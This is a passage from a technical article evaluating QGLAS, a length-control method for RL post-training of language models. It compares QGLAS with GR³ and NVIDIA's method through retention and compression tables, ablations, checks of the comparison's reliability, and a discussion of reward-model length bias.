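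The order also stays the same here, but QGLAS does not guarantee this. With both $\beta$ values doubled, C would rise to +0.64 and overtake A. In the stored training groups, QGLAS reversed the order of 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of pairs of good responses, depending on the source of the reward. Most of these pairs were close in quality. When the reward came from the reward model, QGLAS reversed 12.3 per cent of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest quality gaps and none in the fifth with the largest.

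The next table compares what the methods guarantee about the training signal.

| Method | Signs of advantages | Order of responses |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Group Relative Length Control | Can change | Can change |
| GR³, graded rewards | Can change | Can change |
| GR³, rewards of 0 or 1 | Correct responses can turn negative | Correct stay above wrong |
| Penalty on correct responses only (below 1) | Correct responses can turn negative | Correct stay above wrong |
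| DRPO (verifier only) | Kept | Correct stay above wrong |
| *Think When You Need*, version for reward models | Can change | Kept |
| QGLAS | Kept | Can change among good responses |

Neither the safeguards described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* nor GR³'s calibration rule covers a long, good response like A.

### Results at equal compression

To compare methods, the researchers define two percentages. Quality-gain retention is the share of the improvement from training on quality alone that survives length control. If $S$ is the average benchmark score, it equals

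$$\frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{quality only}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

The compression rate is the reduction in average response length, counting both trace and answer, relative to the policy trained on quality alone.

They trained two models for 1,000 steps with GSPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. The 13,000 prompts cover instruction-following, writing and help with decisions, and come from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A conventional reward model scored the responses. They then chose the settings of GR³ and NVIDIA's method whose compression was closest to that of QGLAS. Of the three benchmarks, IFBench uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions. The other two are parts of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 judges the responses.

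| Model and training | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens | Retention | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 | – | – |
| Quality only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 | 100% | 0% |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| NVIDIA's method | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 2,877 | 74.9% | 31.6% |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 | 102.0% | 32.4% |
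| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 | – | – |
| Quality only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 | 100% | 0% |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| NVIDIA's method | 37.3 | 49.2 | 77.9 | 4,935 | 68.3% | 31.5% |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 | 98.4% | 31.9% |

QGLAS kept 98.4 to 102.0 per cent of the gain at about 32 per cent compression, while the other two methods kept 68.3 to 75.5 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, responses with QGLAS were 25 per cent shorter than before training, so it removed far more length than training had added.

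Retention is an average that hides large differences between tasks. Creative writing accounts for about nine-tenths of Qwen3-4B's net gain from quality-only training, so it largely determines that model's retention. On hard prompts alone, QGLAS kept 88 per cent of the model's gain, NVIDIA's method 83 per cent and GR³ 27 per cent. QGLAS's clear advantage over NVIDIA's method on Qwen3-4B is therefore mostly in creative writing. On GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS also led on hard prompts, by about ten points.

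Keeping every sign did not prevent losses under stronger length pressure. With the $\beta$ values doubled, compression rose to 46.0 per cent and retention fell to 74.1 per cent. Retention was lower at similar compression with NVIDIA's method (53.5 per cent at 46.9 per cent compression) and GR³ (45.4 per cent at 49.1 per cent compression). The mildest setting of QGLAS shortened responses by 13.8 per cent and raised retention to 111.3 per cent.

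### Are the reversed signs to blame?

To find out, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ at $\alpha = 0.3$ and repaired only the advantages whose sign it had reversed.

| Treatment of reversed advantages | Retention | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| Set to zero | 86.8% | 32.5% |
| Sign corrected, size from GR³ | 83.6% | 30.9% |
| Replaced with the quality advantage | 80.0% | 31.4% |

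All three repairs helped, and setting the reversed advantages to zero closed about two-fifths of the gap to QGLAS. This is good evidence that reversals cause some of the damage, especially as they affected only about one response in 20 with this reward. Oddly, restoring the original advantage helped least, although it is the most faithful repair. But average scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about half a point, equivalent to four or five points of retention, so the ranking of the three repairs could be due to chance.

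The researchers also removed parts of QGLAS one at a time. When a structural change altered the compression, they adjusted the strength to bring the compression back to a similar level. They measured the sign reversals separately, on stored responses.

| Version of QGLAS | Signs reversed | Retention | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 102.0% | 32.4% |
| Bonus added to the reward instead of the advantage | 0.99% | 87.9% | 32.5% |
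| Penalty for longer good responses as well | 2.71% | 83.4% | 33.9% |
| Bonus for short responses of any quality | 3.80% | 74.6% | 33.5% |
| All three changes together | – | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Same strength $\lambda$ in every group | 0% | 82.0% | 30.2% |
| Same $s_+$ in every group | 0% | 88.9% | 29.8% |
| Same $s_{\text{all}}$ in every group | 0% | 84.7% | 29.6% |

Among the three changes to the structure, those that reversed more signs had lower retention. But the version with a fixed strength reversed no signs and had a retention of only 82.0 per cent, less than the version that added the bonus to the reward and reversed about 1 per cent. The fixed strength was 0.1833, the average over a full QGLAS run. A bonus of this strength can easily override the order of good responses in a group where they differ by only 0.05, but it has little effect in a group with large differences. Adapting the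 strength to each group therefore seems to matter about as much as keeping the signs.

The result for adding the bonus to the reward is harder to explain than it looks. Without standardisation, the only difference between the two versions is that one subtracts the group's average bonus from every advantage. In theory, subtracting the same constant from every response's advantage leaves the average update unchanged, which is also why GRPO can subtract a mean reward. Over many groups, the two versions should therefore push the policy in nearly the same direction, even though some advantages differ in sign.

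This rule does not hold for GSPO, which divides each response's update by the response's length, so adding a positive constant favours shorter responses. QGLAS adds such a constant whenever it gives bonuses without subtracting their average. This may be why, at equal strength, the complete method shortened responses by 32.4 per cent and the reward-level version by only 25.0 per cent. Testing QGLAS with an algorithm that does not divide by length would show how much of its advantage depends on GSPO.

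The paper justifies the rule as a way to stay close to training on quality alone, and assumes that staying close is worthwhile. It does not claim that the sign is the only correct thing to preserve.

### How reliable is the comparison?

The developers of QGLAS ran the competing methods themselves, and neither ran in its original setting. For GR³, they used $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 200 times the value Li and colleagues chose for chat. A larger value is reasonable because the rewards here are measured against the group's median and mostly stay out of the flat part of the sigmoid. Still, the experiment tests GR³'s formula, not its published recipe for chat. They ran NVIDIA's method with a conventional reward model instead of its ring of pairwise comparisons.

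Only Qwen3-4B had repeated runs, three for each method in the matched comparison. QGLAS had the highest average score of the length-controlled methods each time, by 2.0 to 4.2 points. GLM-4.7-Flash was trained once per method because of the cost.

GPT-4.1 may also favour longer answers. The reported lengths combine traces and answers. NVIDIA's method separately discourages long answers, while QGLAS counts only the total length. QGLAS could therefore have shortened the traces more and left the judge with longer answers. The researchers recalculated the Arena-Hard scores for Qwen3-4B with a statistical control for length.

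| Training | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing | Creative writing, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Quality only | 21.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 14.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| NVIDIA's method | 20.1 | 16.9 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 17.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 |

QGLAS stays ahead of both competitors under the length control, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain its lead. A second judge, a large Qwen model, ranked the four training methods in the same order, but no human raters took part. On hard prompts, the control shrinks the gain from quality-only training from 5.4 points to 1.6, which is close to the margin of error. Any method therefore had little gain to preserve on that benchmark, unless the control also removed credit for useful detail.

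### Faults in the quality score

QGLAS preserves the quality signal, including its errors. On IFBench, training on quality alone, without length control, lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 53.0 to 40.1. With QGLAS, both scores fell about a point further. The reward model seems to be the cause, because training with either of two other judges raised Qwen3-4B's score to about 33. One judge checked a list of criteria written for each prompt, and the other gave a single overall score. With these judges, QGLAS kept 99.4 per cent of the average gain at 28 to 29 per cent compression, but the researchers did not test the competing methods with them.

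Length bias remains in the same way. In the earlier example, a slightly biased judge scored four equally good responses of 400, 440, 484 and 532 tokens from 3.50 for the shortest to 3.53 for the longest. Only the two longer responses have positive advantages, so only they are eligible for a bonus. The 484-token response gains about 0.001, too little to catch up with the longest, and training still suppresses the two shortest. GR³ with $\alpha = 0.33$ would rank the shortest first. Letting length override the score can correct a biased judge, but it risks overriding a sound one. QGLAS does not let length override the score, so developers have to remove the bias from the judge beforehand.

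QGLAS also exerts no pressure on length in groups where a verifier finds every response correct, because no response then has a positive advantage. *Think Dense, Not Long* applies its full length pressure in exactly these groups. QGLAS could therefore shorten answers to easy questions only indirectly, through what the policy learns from groups with mixed results.

### Using QGLAS with ranking-based rewards

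All the experiments used judges that score each response separately. QGLAS would also preserve the signs of advantages computed from win counts or ranks, but $\lambda$ would no longer adapt to how close the responses are in quality. If a consistent judge compares all pairs among eight responses, the win counts are always 0 to 7. The spread among the good responses is then always 3, $s_{\text{all}}$ is always 5.25, and $\lambda$ is always 2.25, whether the best four responses are nearly tied or far apart.

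A bonus of that size exceeds a two-place gap in the ranking, so the fourth-best response, with an advantage of +0.5, could rise to +2.75 and overtake the second-best, at +2.5. That would be harmless if the two were almost equally good, but we can't tell from the win counts whether they are. Rewards that keep some information about margins, such as shares of repeated votes or the averaged helpfulness scores from NVIDIA's ring, would let the strength vary between groups again.
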